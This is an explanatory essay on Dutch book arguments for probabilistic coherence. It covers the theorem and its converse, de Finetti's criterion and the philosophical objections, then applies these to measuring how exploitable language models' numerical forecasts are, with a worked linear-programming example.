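# Is non-exploitability the right standard for the coherence of AI systems' credences?

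## What is a Dutch book, and what does the theorem about it prove?

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the bettor's own degrees of belief, that together lose the bettor money in every possible outcome. Since the 1920s, philosophers and statisticians have used the idea to argue that a person's degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability. Nobody is sure where the name comes from. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Alan Hájek finds it in print by 1955 and regards the usual story about seventeenth-century Dutch merchants as speculation.

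The idea has lately been applied to language models, which give numerical answers when people ask how likely a natural disaster or a recession is. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treat these numbers as betting prices and compute how much an opponent could be certain of winning against them. The check needs only the numbers and the logical relations between the claims, so it can be done before anyone knows what happens. Whether AI systems should have to pass it depends first on what it can detect, which can be worked out with some fairly short mathematics.

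### Credences as prices

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. Credences behave like probabilities if they obey three axioms. No claim gets a credence below 0. A claim that is certain to be true gets 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. People and machines break this third axiom, called additivity, most often.

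To bet against a belief, an opponent needs a price for it. Suppose a believer has credence *x* that it will rain tomorrow, and a bet pays 1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Weighting each payoff by her credence in it gives *x* × 1 + (1 − *x*) × 0 = *x*. On the fair-price reading, her credence is therefore the price at which she is equally willing to buy or sell the bet. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to weighing iron on a balance. The experimenter varies the price until the believer is indifferent, and that price gives her credence, much as the number of standard kilograms that balance the iron gives its mass.

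Now suppose her credence in rain is 0.6 and her credence in no rain is also 0.6. She will pay 0.60 for a bet on rain and 0.60 for a bet on no rain, or 1.20 in total. Exactly one of the bets will win and pay 1, so she loses 0.20 whether or not it rains.

Buying a bet on no rain for 0.60 has the same effect on her wealth, wet or dry, as selling a bet on rain for 0.40. Her loss is therefore the same as if she had bought a bet on rain at 0.60 and sold it at 0.40. Economists call the profit from such a gap arbitrage, and an opponent can collect it without any opinion about the weather.

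### The theorem

The rain case generalises. Let *A* and *B* be claims that cannot both be true, let *a* and *b* be the believer's credences in them, and let *c* be her credence in "*A* or *B*". Suppose first that *c* is smaller than *a* + *b*. The opponent sells her a bet on *A* for *a* and a bet on *B* for *b*, and buys a bet on "*A* or *B*" from her for *c*. Each bet pays 1 if it wins. Her gains and losses are as follows.

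| What happens | Bet on *A*, bought | Bet on *B*, bought | Bet on "*A* or *B*", sold | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* is true | 1 − *a* | −*b* | *c* − 1 | *c* − *a* − *b* |
| *B* is true | −*a* | 1 − *b* | *c* − 1 | *c* − *a* − *b* |
| Neither is true | −*a* | −*b* | *c* | *c* − *a* − *b* |

The total is the same in every row, and by assumption it is negative. Together, the two bets she holds pay exactly what she owes on the third, so only the difference in price remains. With the textbook's credences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, she loses 0.10. If *c* is instead larger than *a* + *b*, the opponent reverses every trade and her total becomes *a* + *b* − *c*, which is again negative.

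In the rain example, "*A* or *B*" is "rain or no rain", which is certain, so *c* is 1 and the table gives 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. The third bet doesn't affect this total, since it only swaps 1 now for 1 later.

Breaches of the other two axioms are even easier to exploit. A believer who gives a credence of 0.9 to a proposition that is certain to be true will sell a bet on it for 0.90 and then have to pay out 1. A believer with a negative credence in a proposition will pay someone to take a bet on it from her, and she may then have to pay out 1 as well. Together, the cases give the Dutch book theorem: if a set of prices breaks the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

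### The converse

If everybody were open to a sure loss, including people who obey the axioms, the Dutch book theorem alone would give no reason to obey them. Hájek compares this to death. People who break any given rule will eventually die, but that is no reason to keep the rule, because the people who keep it die too. The converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, supplies the missing protection by showing that if a set of prices obeys the axioms, no Dutch book at those prices exists.

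Suppose the believer's credences are probabilities. Then every bet at her own price has an expected gain of zero, where the expected gain is the average of her gains across outcomes, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The expected gain of a collection of bets is the sum of the expected gains of the individual bets, so it is also zero, however many bets the opponent combines and whatever the stakes. If she lost money in every outcome, the average would be negative, so at least one outcome must leave her no worse off.

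Suppose a believer has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, and the opponent sells her two bets on rain and buys one bet on no rain from her. If it rains, she gains 0.80 on the first two bets and 0.40 on the third, for a total of 1.20. If it stays dry, she loses 1.20 on the first two and 0.60 on the third, for a total of 1.80. She could lose money, but she isn't sure to, and her expected gain by her own credences, 0.6 × 1.20 − 0.4 × 1.80, is zero.

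The converse holds under three conditions. Kemeny and Lehman allowed only finitely many bets. All the bets must also be made at one set of prices, because bets placed before and after a believer learns something can guarantee them a loss even if their credences obey the axioms at each moment. And "every possible outcome" must mean the same thing in the axioms as in the bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of "nothing is both red and green all over". This is not a truth of logic, so a believer can doubt it without breaking axioms that concern only logical truths, but anyone who bets against it is sure to lose. In practice a tester avoids this problem by listing the possible outcomes in advance.

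### De Finetti's equivalence

Nobody has a credence in every claim, and a tester can only ask about so many. When the list of claims is short, there may be something plainly wrong with the credences even though no one can identify an axiom they break.

Suppose a football match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win, and someone gives a credence of 0.5 to each of three claims: that the home side will not lose, that the away side will not lose, and that there will be a winner. The probability axioms don't constrain these credences directly, because none of the claims is certain and any two of them can be true together. Any two of the credences are consistent with the axioms, but all three together are not. Exactly two of the claims come true whatever the result, so an opponent who buys a bet on each claim for 0.50, with a payout of 1 if it is true, pays 1.50 and collects 2.

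The credences fail here because no probability distribution over the three results gives all three claims a probability of 0.5. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti made the existence of such a distribution the general criterion. In the version in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a finite set of credences admits no Dutch book if and only if it extends to a probability distribution. A set of credences extends to a distribution if each of the finest outcomes in play (home win, draw, away win) can be given a non-negative probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1, so that every stated credence equals the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes in which the claim is true. Credences that meet this condition are called *coherent*.

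The "if and only if" matters for testing because a tester who searches every possible combination of bets on a set of answers and finds no Dutch book knows that those answers are consistent with the probability axioms. The tester does not learn which distribution the answers came from, since many may fit. Adding the answer to another question could also create a Dutch book, as adding the third football credence did, even though the credences passed when tested two at a time.

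De Finetti also explained the equivalence geometrically, and *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, works through his explanation. If we plot credence in rain along one axis and credence in no rain along the other, a wet day is the point (1, 0) and a dry day is the point (0, 1). The coherent pairs of credences are the weighted averages of these two points, which form the straight line between them. The pair (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The two pairs differ by 0.1 in each direction, and these equal differences show how to construct the Dutch book, by selling the believer bets with equal stakes on rain and on no rain.

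With more claims, the line becomes a solid shape in more dimensions, with the possible outcomes at its corners. If the credences lie outside the shape, bets with stakes proportional to the gap between the credences and the nearest point of the shape lose in every outcome, which proves the theorem. If the credences lie inside the shape, they are a weighted average of the corners. The gains and losses on any set of bets then average to zero with the same weights, so they cannot all be losses, which proves the converse.

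### From prices to beliefs

The theorem applies to any numbers that someone agrees to treat as betting prices, even numbers from a dice roll. To show that a believer *ought* to have coherent credences, an argument needs further premises.

Hájek sets out a Dutch book argument that anyone whose credences break the probability axioms is irrational. The argument first assumes that a believer's credences match her betting prices. By the theorem, if those prices break the axioms, there is a Dutch book at those prices. The argument then claims that if there is a Dutch book, she is open to a loss whatever happens, and that anyone open to such a loss is irrational. It also relies on what philosophers call the package principle, that someone who would pay 0.60 for each of two bets would pay 1.20 for both. Critics have attacked every step except the theorem, which nobody disputes.

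The argument's two founders made slightly different claims. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wanted to measure belief through preferences. He showed that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much she values the possible results. He mentioned the Dutch book only in passing, remarking that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could have a book made against him, and that obeying those laws brings a consistency between odds which will "prevent a book being made against you". Philosophers still disagree about how much of his argument Ramsey meant to rest on this point. In a 1929 postscript, "Probability and Partial Belief", he moved further from psychology and treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory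 that people act to maximise expected utility.

In 1937, de Finetti treated a degree of belief as nothing more than the rate at which a person would bet, and he called degrees of belief that allow a Dutch book "incoherent". Both men thought of this fault as a kind of inconsistency. On that view, the believer in the rain example goes wrong by putting two prices on one thing, and the lost money is a symptom of that mistake.

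### Where a language model's number comes from

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, called its *context*. The software picks one token, adds it to the context, and repeats the process. If a user asks for the chance of rain, the model generates the characters "0.6" the same way as the rest of its reply, often after several paragraphs of written reasoning. Researchers can also skip the written number and read the probability the model gives to the token "yes". Either way, the result depends on the *elicitation* procedure, which includes the wording of the question, the rest of the context, and whether anyone averages repeated answers. Andrews and Sarkar, in the basic version of their experiment, gave each model 60 days of returns on an unnamed stock, told it it was a forecaster,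 and asked for the probability of one event to four decimal places. They asked each question in a separate session so that no answer could influence another. Because the choice of tokens is partly random, they asked their main model each question five times.

A number obtained like this may not be a credence in Ramsey and de Finetti's sense. A model learns its token probabilities by predicting text, and how often people write a claim after a given passage can differ from how likely the claim is to be true. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes a case in which a model that had learned the patterns of its training text perfectly would give the same claim a higher probability in one context than in another. If the two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, an opponent could buy a bet on the claim at the lower price and sell it at the higher, making the same 0.20 as in the rain example. Andrews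 and Sarkar present coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs. The "profit" in their results measures incoherence and is not money that anyone could earn, since the models place no bets.

### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

A forecaster can be coherent and badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar imagine one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent. Those credences fit a probability distribution that puts all its weight on a single outcome, and no opponent can make a Dutch book against them. Finding the error requires comparing the forecast with what the stocks did.

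The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim came true, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.6 for rain scores 0.16 if it rains, since the gap is 0.4, and 0.36 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes are.

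A forecaster is well *calibrated* if their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70 per cent of the claims they give 70 per cent come true, and likewise at every other level. Calibration too falls short of accuracy. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for no rain every day is calibrated and coherent, but has a Brier score of 0.21 and doesn't help people decide whether to take an umbrella on a given day. A forecaster who always knew the next day's weather, and said 1 or 0 accordingly, would also be calibrated and coherent, but would have a Brier score of 0.

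## Does openness to a sure loss show that credences are irrational?

Written out in full, with the package principle as a step of its own, the Dutch book argument against incoherent credences runs:

1. If a rational person has credence *x* in a claim, she is willing to buy or sell, for *x*, a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true.
2. If she is willing to take each of several bets, she is willing to take them all together.
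3. If her credences break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices loses her money in every possible outcome.
4. Credences that make a person willing to accept a sure loss are irrational.

Therefore, credences that break the probability axioms are irrational. Line 3 is the theorem, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the other lines.

### Does a credence fix a price?

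A person can have faultless credences and still refuse to bet at them. Suppose her credences are 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, which are coherent. She has savings of 10, and the value of money to her grows with the logarithm of what she has, so a loss hurts her more than an equal gain helps. She would pay at most 3.82 for a bet that pays 10 if it rains, and would want at least 6.18 to sell the same bet. At prices between these she will neither buy nor sell, so she has no single price that matches her credence.

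De Finetti's remedy was to keep the stakes small. If the bet pays 0.10 instead of 10, her buying and selling prices both come within about a quarter of one per cent of 0.05. But Ramsey had already noted people's "reluctance to bother with trifles". Susan Vineberg's review of these objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes Darrell Rowbottom's point that the seller of a bet gets money now and may have to pay out later, while the buyer pays now and waits. The two sides of a bet are therefore not equally attractive at the same price. Defenders usually respond by imagining bets that pay in utility, a measure of whatever the person values, and by ignoring the delay.

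Brian Hedden raised an objection in 2013 that still holds under this idealisation. Pettigrew's *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) illustrates it with a man called Cináed, who has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.2 that it won't. Someone offers him £65 for a bet that will cost him £100 if it rains. By line 1 he should accept, since he values the bet at only £60. Hedden thinks he should instead weight each result by his credence in it, as people sensibly do in any other decision. If it rains he is £35 down, and if it stays dry he is £65 up, so the sum is 0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8, and he should turn the offer down.

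Under Hedden's rule, the standard example of a Dutch book no longer produces a sure loss. The believer with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain now has a fair price *p* of 0.50 for either bet, because that is where 0.6 × (1 − *p*) − 0.6 × *p* equals zero. She pays 1.00 for the pair and gets exactly 1 back. Credences equal fair prices in general only if the credences in a claim and in its negation add up to 1, so anyone who starts from line 1 has already assumed a good part of the probability axioms.

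Pettigrew doubts that Hedden's rule is always the right one. Suppose Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that it won't rain, but Dima's credence that it will rain is 0.01 and Esther's is 0.99. Under Hedden's rule, both should pay anything up to £100 for a bet that pays £100 if it rains, because neither gives any weight to the case where they lose. But surely Dima may refuse to pay £99. One response is to let incoherent people follow either rule. Their credences then permit them to accept a Dutch book but don't require it, and a defender of the Dutch book argument can say that permitting it is bad enough.

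Pettigrew's other response drops the bookmaker. A believer who follows Hedden's rule may be safe from Dutch books, but she can still choose an option that is worse than another in every outcome. Suppose again that she has credence 0.6 in rain, 0.6 in no rain, and 1 in "rain or no rain". She must choose between 1.10 whatever the weather and a ticket that pays 1.00 if it rains and 1.01 if it doesn't. The fixed sum is worth 1.10 to her, and the ticket is worth 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 1.01 = 1.206. She therefore takes the ticket and ends up at least 0.09 worse off than if she had taken the fixed sum.

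Pettigrew proves that Hedden's rule never leads to such a choice if the credences are a probability distribution multiplied by a constant no greater than 1, and that with any other credences it sometimes does. This result doesn't quite require credences to be probabilities, since someone could halve all her credences, even in certainties, and still choose sensibly between options. Pettigrew rules this out by going back to the ordinary price rule for claims whose negation has credence 0, the kind of case in which Dima would choose badly by following Hedden's rule. Under the price rule, anyone with a credence below 1 in a certainty is open to a sure loss.

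This argument is better than the original because it doesn't require people to bet at their credences, though it does require them to choose between options by weighting values by their credences. In his later book *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020), Pettigrew defends the standard version against several objections with small adjustments, redesigns it completely to meet two others, and admits that he has no answer to one more.

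### Are fair bets still fair together?

Even if line 1 gives the right prices, they are prices for single bets, and the opponent usually needs several. The argument therefore relies on line 2, the package principle, to price the bets together. Frederic Schick attacked this principle in 1986, and Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, illustrates the objection with a man who has $2 in his pocket. The bus home costs $1, but he would rather take a $6 cab. He is willing to risk $1 for a chance of winning $6 if a die lands on six, because if he loses he can still take the bus. He would accept the same bet on a five. He won't take both because he would have to walk if he lost both, not because anything is wrong with his beliefs about the die.

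A defender can reply that dollars were again the wrong unit, since the man cares about how he gets home. But Schick's objection applies whatever unit the bets pay in, because no principle of consistency requires the value of a combination to equal the sum of the values of its parts.

Armendt replies by asking why anyone would value two bets together at less than the sum of their separate values, once the payoffs include everything the person cares about. The natural answer is that losses matter more as they add up. But then they should also matter more when the stake on a single bet is doubled, so a man who would risk $1 to win $6 on a five might refuse to risk $2 to win $12. This man is objecting to the idea that the same credence should guide him at every stake. Armendt thinks this idea is hard to give up. A sailor who might lose her boat may check the forecast more carefully than a pedestrian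 who might need an umbrella, but the size of the possible loss doesn't change how likely either of them thinks a storm is.

That reply works in only one direction. Some people would pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow policies that cover the same risks, and a dislike of accumulated losses doesn't explain why. Armendt has no general argument against valuing a package at more than its parts. He observes that plausible cases are rare and asks whether they are common enough to matter. For someone who makes many small bets out of a large fortune, both these cases and cases like the bus fare are probably too rare to matter.

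### What is wrong with a loss that never happens?

Very few people lose money because their credences are incoherent. Bookmakers who look for incoherent credences to exploit are rare, and anyone who meets one can decline to bet. A believer with credence 0.6 in each of two incompatible claims might decline because she can see that 1.20 is too much for two tickets that pay 1 each when only one can win.

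In 1976 Jackson and Pargetter tried to avoid this problem by supposing that she must announce prices and accept bets at them, while an opponent chooses the stakes and which side of each bet to take. Vineberg replies that even this doesn't guarantee a loss, since the opponent might not notice that her prices are incoherent, or might pick the side that loses him money. If he is competent and trying to win, she should announce coherent prices. But the price it is wise to announce may be a poor guide to what she should believe. Suppose she has to price a mathematical claim that she knows is either provable or refutable, but she has no idea which. An expert opponent can beat any price between 0 and 1, so she can avoid a loss only by announcing 0 or 1 and being lucky. It would be absurd for her to become certain about the claim for that reason.

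Alan Hájek found a more awkward problem, which he calls the Czech book argument. If the believer with 0.6 and 0.6 *sells* both bets instead of buying them, she collects 1.20 and pays out 1, so she gains 0.20 whatever the weather. Anyone who breaks the axioms can do the same, because reversing every bet in a Dutch book turns a sure loss into a sure gain. People who obey the axioms can't, for the same reason that they are safe from a Dutch book. So an argument with the same structure as the original seems to support *breaking* the axioms, in order to be open to a sure gain.

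Hájek repairs the argument by noting that people take favourable bets as well as fair ones. A favourable bet is one bought for less than the person thinks it is worth, or sold for more. Suppose a coherent believer has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. Somebody offers her a bet that pays 1 if it rains for 0.50, and a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't for 0.30. She buys both for 0.80 and collects 1 whatever the weather. Once favourable bets are allowed, coherent people can make sure gains too, so sure gains no longer count in favour of incoherence. Incoherent people can still suffer sure losses, but coherent people can't, because a set of bets that each have an expected gain of zero or more can't have a negative expected gain in total.

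The repair answers the mirror argument. Incoherence doesn't give access to extra profits. If somebody is willing to pay 1.20 for the pair of bets, every coherent believer who looks at the whole offer will see that it is worth 0.20 to her and take it. But the repair leaves line 4 as weak as before. An incoherent person may never meet a bookmaker, or may meet only generous ones, and it is hard to see why the mere possibility of a loss should make her irrational.

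### Two values for one thing

Many defenders agree that the loss itself isn't what makes the credences irrational. In "Truth and Probability", just before he mentioned a book, Ramsey complained that the choice of someone with incoherent credences "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". Brian Skyrms took this dependence to be the real fault, and Armendt developed the idea. Take again the believer with credences of 0.4 in *A*, 0.2 in *B* and 0.5 in "*A* or *B*", where *A* and *B* can't both be true. Equal bets on *A* and on *B* amount to a single bet on "*A* or *B*", yet she seems to value it at 0.60 under one description and 0.50 under the other. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency" and treats the bookmaker as a dramatic way to illustrate it.

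On this reading, it doesn't matter whether any bookmaker exists. The mirror argument also loses its force, because it is inconsistent to put two values on one thing even if she happens to profit by it. Armendt allows that the inconsistency may be slight and that a large enough reward could make it worth tolerating, but it is still a flaw in her judgements.

The package principle causes trouble here as well. The pair of bets is the same thing as the single bet on "*A* or *B*", but she never valued the pair at 0.60. She valued one bet at 0.40 and the other at 0.20, and her opponent added them up. Armendt therefore still needs his argument about stakes. Vineberg adds that some incoherent people don't seem to give the same thing two values. For example, someone who has never heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be less than certain of it. Armendt could say that she values a bet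 on the theorem less than a gift of the same money, although the two come to the same thing, but she has no way of knowing that they do.

David Christensen thinks that this approach puts the fault in the wrong place. In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996), he asks us to imagine beings that have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If one of them thought *P* more likely than "*P* or *Q*", something would surely be wrong with its beliefs, and inconsistent preferences couldn't be the problem, because it has none. In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001), he supports this by pointing out that beliefs do much more than guide choices. A film character gets more frightened as he becomes more confident that a stranger is in the house, and patients who are confident that a drug works often improve after taking a placebo. Since betting is only one of many things that beliefs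 affect, Christensen sees no reason to define beliefs by bets.

He proposes a looser connection. A credence of 2/3 *sanctions* a bet at matching odds, meaning that it justifies regarding the bet as fair, other things being equal, whether or not the person would ever take it. If someone's credences sanction each bet in a set that is bound to lose overall, something is wrong with the credences.

Patrick Maher's first objection concerned the phrase "other things being equal". A set of bets may be bad only because other things are not equal, as when a second loss costs a man his bus fare, and then the beliefs behind the bets may not be at fault. Maher also argued that Christensen needs a further rule that if someone's credences sanction each of two bets, they also sanction the sum of the two. This rule can fail when credences aren't additive, so defending it by appeal to additivity assumes what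 the argument was supposed to prove.

To meet the complaint about other things being equal, Christensen restricts the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value every unit of it equally. For them, one bet can't change what another is worth. Suppose a simple agent has credence 1/3 in *P* and 1/3 in not-*P*. Her credences sanction selling a bet on each that pays 1 if it wins, for a total of 2/3. She will have to pay out on one of them, so she is certain to lose 1/3. Christensen says he is relying here not on additivity but on the vaguer idea that if the bets don't fit together, neither do the beliefs that justified them. He thinks this idea would appeal to people who have no opinion about additivity.

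An opponent of additivity can still resist Christensen's argument. She might hold that when evidence is scarce, the right credences in a proposition and its negation are 1/3 each. She might also pay at most 1/3 for a bet on either, and want at least 2/3 before selling one. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her at those prices. She denies that a credence sanctions buying and selling a bet at the same price, even for a simple agent, and Christensen can only answer that his premise seems very plausible.

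Vineberg objects that the simple agent's bad bets come from her beliefs *together with* her love of money, so it's premature to blame her beliefs alone, and even more so to blame the same beliefs in people with other values. Wolfgang Schwarz offers a way to assign the blame in a 2018 blog post, *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*. For any incoherent person, there could be another with exactly the same credences who cares only about the money from the transaction in front of her. If offered a Dutch book, this second person takes an avoidable loss while trying to make as much money as she can. Nothing is wrong with her aims, so Schwarz concludes that the fault must be in her credences, which the first person shares.

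Hedden's objection suggests that the fault lies in the rule the bettor used to price the bets, but she does badly under Hedden's rule too. If she prices bets at her credences, she buys two tickets for 1.20 and gets 1 back. If she follows Hedden's rule, she turns down a certain 1.10 for a ticket that never pays more than 1.01. When both of the obvious ways of acting on a set of credences lead to results like these, it is reasonable to suspect the credences. Vineberg's conclusion is a little weaker. She accepts that, under idealised assumptions, the Dutch book exposes a defect in how a person values her options, but she leaves open whether incoherent credences are irrational in someone who doesn't use them to value options.

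### A system with no money

Inferring a person's credences from her bets is difficult because money has diminishing value and small stakes may bore her. Neither problem affects the interpretation of a language model's answers, since the model has no savings and a tester can simply ask it for the chance of rain. But the number it gives is a price only if somebody trades at it, and the model doesn't. Taken literally, line 1 is therefore false of a model that only answers questions, and the willingness to bet has to come from its users.

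Suppose a company owns an outdoor swimming pool, which loses business when it rains, and an indoor one, which loses business when it is dry. In separate conversations, the pools' managers each ask the same model for the chance of the weather that hurts their pool, and each gets the answer 0.6. Each therefore agrees to pay 0.60 for every 1 of insurance cover against that weather. The company pays 1.20 in total and collects 1 whether or not it rains, so it loses 0.20 while the model loses nothing.

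The loss is certain only because both managers draw on one account. If the pools had different owners, one owner would gain 0.40 and the other would lose 0.60, and neither could have known in advance which it would be. If only one manager had asked, the result would depend on how accurate the 0.6 was, and the answer the model would have given to the other manager would have no financial effect. The package principle, though, is easier to defend for a company like this than for the man with his bus fare. A large firm's small gains and losses on separate contracts roughly add up, and if they don't, the reason lies in the firm's finances and doesn't excuse the model's answers.

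The complaint that no bookmaker exists is also weaker for AI systems than for people. As Rabinowicz describes these arguments, the bookmaker knows no more than the person he exploits. A stranger's credences are hard to find out, but anyone with access to the same model can ask it the same questions and look for answers that are inconsistent with each other. Someone who knows that the company sets its prices this way can also choose which side of each contract to take. The company would make 0.20 by *selling* both kinds of cover at 0.60, as in Hájek's mirror argument, but an informed opponent wouldn't buy them.

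Users can sometimes protect themselves by changing the rule that turns answers into prices. A user who asks about both rain and no rain could divide each answer by their total, which gives the same prices as Hedden's rule, and pay 0.50 for each bet. But this only helps if the answers don't add up to 1. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Cináed has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. When he also considers wind, he has credence 0.2 in rain with wind, 0.2 in rain without wind, 0.3 in dry weather with wind, and 0.3 in dry weather without wind. Both sets add up to 1, so rescaling changes nothing. Yet if he must bet on either rain or dry weather at the same price, he should choose rain by the first set and dry weather by the second. A user whose model gave these answers would get opposite advice depending on which questions she asked.

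All this gives users a practical reason to care about coherence, and developers too if they expect people to combine a model's answers. It doesn't make the model irrational in the sense of line 4. Someone who accepts a sure loss is acting against her own interests, but a model that only answers questions has staked nothing. Armendt's reading doesn't easily apply to the model either. The inconsistency he describes is that of someone who puts two values on one option at the same time, using beliefs that guide her choices. A model that gives a forecast isn't choosing between options, and it is far from obvious that answers from two separate conversations belong to one mind.

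Christensen's reading holds up best, because he designed it for beings that might have no preferences at all. If a model's numbers express degrees of belief, then a simple agent with the same degrees of belief would be open to a sure loss, and the beliefs are at fault in both. But if the numbers only imitate what forecasters tend to write, the simple agent has beliefs that the model never had, and her losses can't show anything wrong with the model's beliefs. Whatever is going on inside the model, the numbers are flawed as advice, because someone who cares only about money would expose herself to a sure loss if she adopted all of them as buying and selling prices.

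The case changes if the company lets the model buy the insurance itself. The model then acts on its numbers, as Armendt requires, and wastes money it was supposed to save, although the money is still the company's. But the model might buy cover against rain in one conversation and cover against dry weather in another, with no record in either of the other purchase. The company could then avoid the loss by having the model handle both kinds of cover in a single conversation.

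## How is the degree of exploitability measured?

The pool company's loss depends on how much cover its managers buy. If they buy cover that pays 1 against each kind of weather, the company loses 0.20, and if the cover pays 1,000, it loses 200, though the model's two answers are 0.6 in both cases. Doubling every stake in a Dutch book doubles the sure loss, so we can't measure how incoherent the credences are by the loss alone.

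One response to this problem is to stop measuring size, as Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) do in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They treat a Dutch book as a yes-or-no test and report how often a model's answers allow one. This discards information about how large each violation is. In separate chats, they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro whether a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and whether someone who isn't a Democrat would, and got 50 and 55 per cent. When they asked whether China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and whether it would not, they got 35 and 88 per cent. Each pair counts as one violation, although the election answers add up to 105 per cent and the Taiwan answers to 123.

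The alternative is to divide the loss by something that grows with the stakes. In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) divide the sure loss by the amount that one of the two sides has put up. Andrews caps the total stake at 1, where a bet's stake is what it pays if it wins, and Andrews and Sarkar follow him. The exploitability of the credences is then the largest profit that an opponent can guarantee within this limit. It is 0.025 for the election answers and 0.115 for the Taiwan answers.

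### Finding the best Dutch book

It is easy to see which bets to place when there are two claims, but finding them for fourteen requires a computer and linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity when everything in the problem is a weighted sum.

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate their measure with an unusually incoherent set of answers about a stock's return on the next trading day. Returns are expressed in standard deviations of the stock's recent returns. The model gave a credence of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The wide range is the two narrow ones joined together, so the model's credence in it should have been the sum of the other two, 0.7833.

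The tester first lists the possible outcomes, distinguished only by which events happen in them. The three events here give three outcomes: the return lands in the lower range, in the upper range, or outside both. The tester then fills in a table called the incidence matrix, entering 1 if an event happens in a given outcome and 0 if it doesn't.

| Event | Credence | Lower range | Upper range | Outside both |
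|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Next come the stakes. Write *b* for the opponent's stake on an event, positive if he buys the bet and negative if he sells it. If *p* is the credence and *M* is the 1 or 0 in the table, he makes *b* × (*M* − *p*) on that event. Adding these amounts down a column gives his total profit in that outcome, and the lowest of the column totals is the profit he can guarantee. The linear program looks for the stakes that make this lowest total as large as possible:

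- maximise *t*,
- such that his total profit is at least *t* in every outcome,
- and the sizes of his stakes, ignoring plus and minus signs, add up to at most 1.

Andrews points out that a computer can solve this in time polynomial in the number of events and finest outcomes, although there can be very many such outcomes.

In the example, the opponent's best plan is to buy a third of a unit on each narrow range and sell a third of a unit on the wide one. He pays 0.2611 and receives 0.2722. The payouts cancel in every outcome, as with the bets on *A*, *B* and "*A* or *B*", so he keeps the difference, which is 0.01113 before rounding.

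### Profit as distance

No other set of bets on the three ranges would guarantee the opponent a larger profit for the same total stake. To see why, suppose we raise both of the narrow credences by 0.01113 and lower the wide one by the same amount, which makes the three coherent. Each original price is within 0.01113 of the adjusted credence, so a bet at that price has an expected profit, judged by the adjusted credences, of at most 0.01113 per unit staked. A set of bets with a total stake of 1 therefore has an expected profit of at most 0.01113, and its guaranteed profit can't be larger than its expected profit.

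By this reasoning, the exploitability of any set of credences is at most its distance from the nearest coherent set. The distance between two sets is the largest change to any single credence needed to get from one to the other.

Andrews and Sarkar prove that the profit an opponent can guarantee always equals the smallest possible greatest gap between the stated credences and coherent ones. This can be explained with a game in which the opponent chooses his stakes and a rival picks a probability distribution over the outcomes, trying to make his expected profit as low as possible. If the opponent chooses first, the rival puts all the probability on the outcome that is worst for him, so his expected profit is the profit he can guarantee. If the rival chooses first, her distribution fixes a set of coherent credences. The opponent then does best to put his whole stake on the claim where her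 credence and the stated one are furthest apart, and his expected profit is that gap. She therefore chooses the distribution that makes the greatest gap as small as possible. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, the order of moves in a game like this doesn't affect the result, so the two quantities are equal. Mathematicians call this kind of equality duality.

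The result isn't new. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* gives much the same proof and traces the equivalence to earlier work, including *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2015), which showed that distance-based and Dutch-book measures of incoherence coincide.

The equality makes the numbers much easier to interpret. Whatever the right probabilities for the stock were, at least one of the model's three answers was off by 0.01113 or more. The equality also limits how much exploitability rounding alone can produce. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding moves each answer by at most 0.00005. If the unrounded answers were coherent, the exploitability can't be greater than that.

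### Choosing a cap

There are other ways to stop the loss from growing without limit besides capping the total stake, and the method chosen can change which of two sets of credences looks worse. Compare the believer who has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain with one who has credence 0.13 in each of ten horses winning a race. Exactly one horse will win, so the second believer's credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.30.

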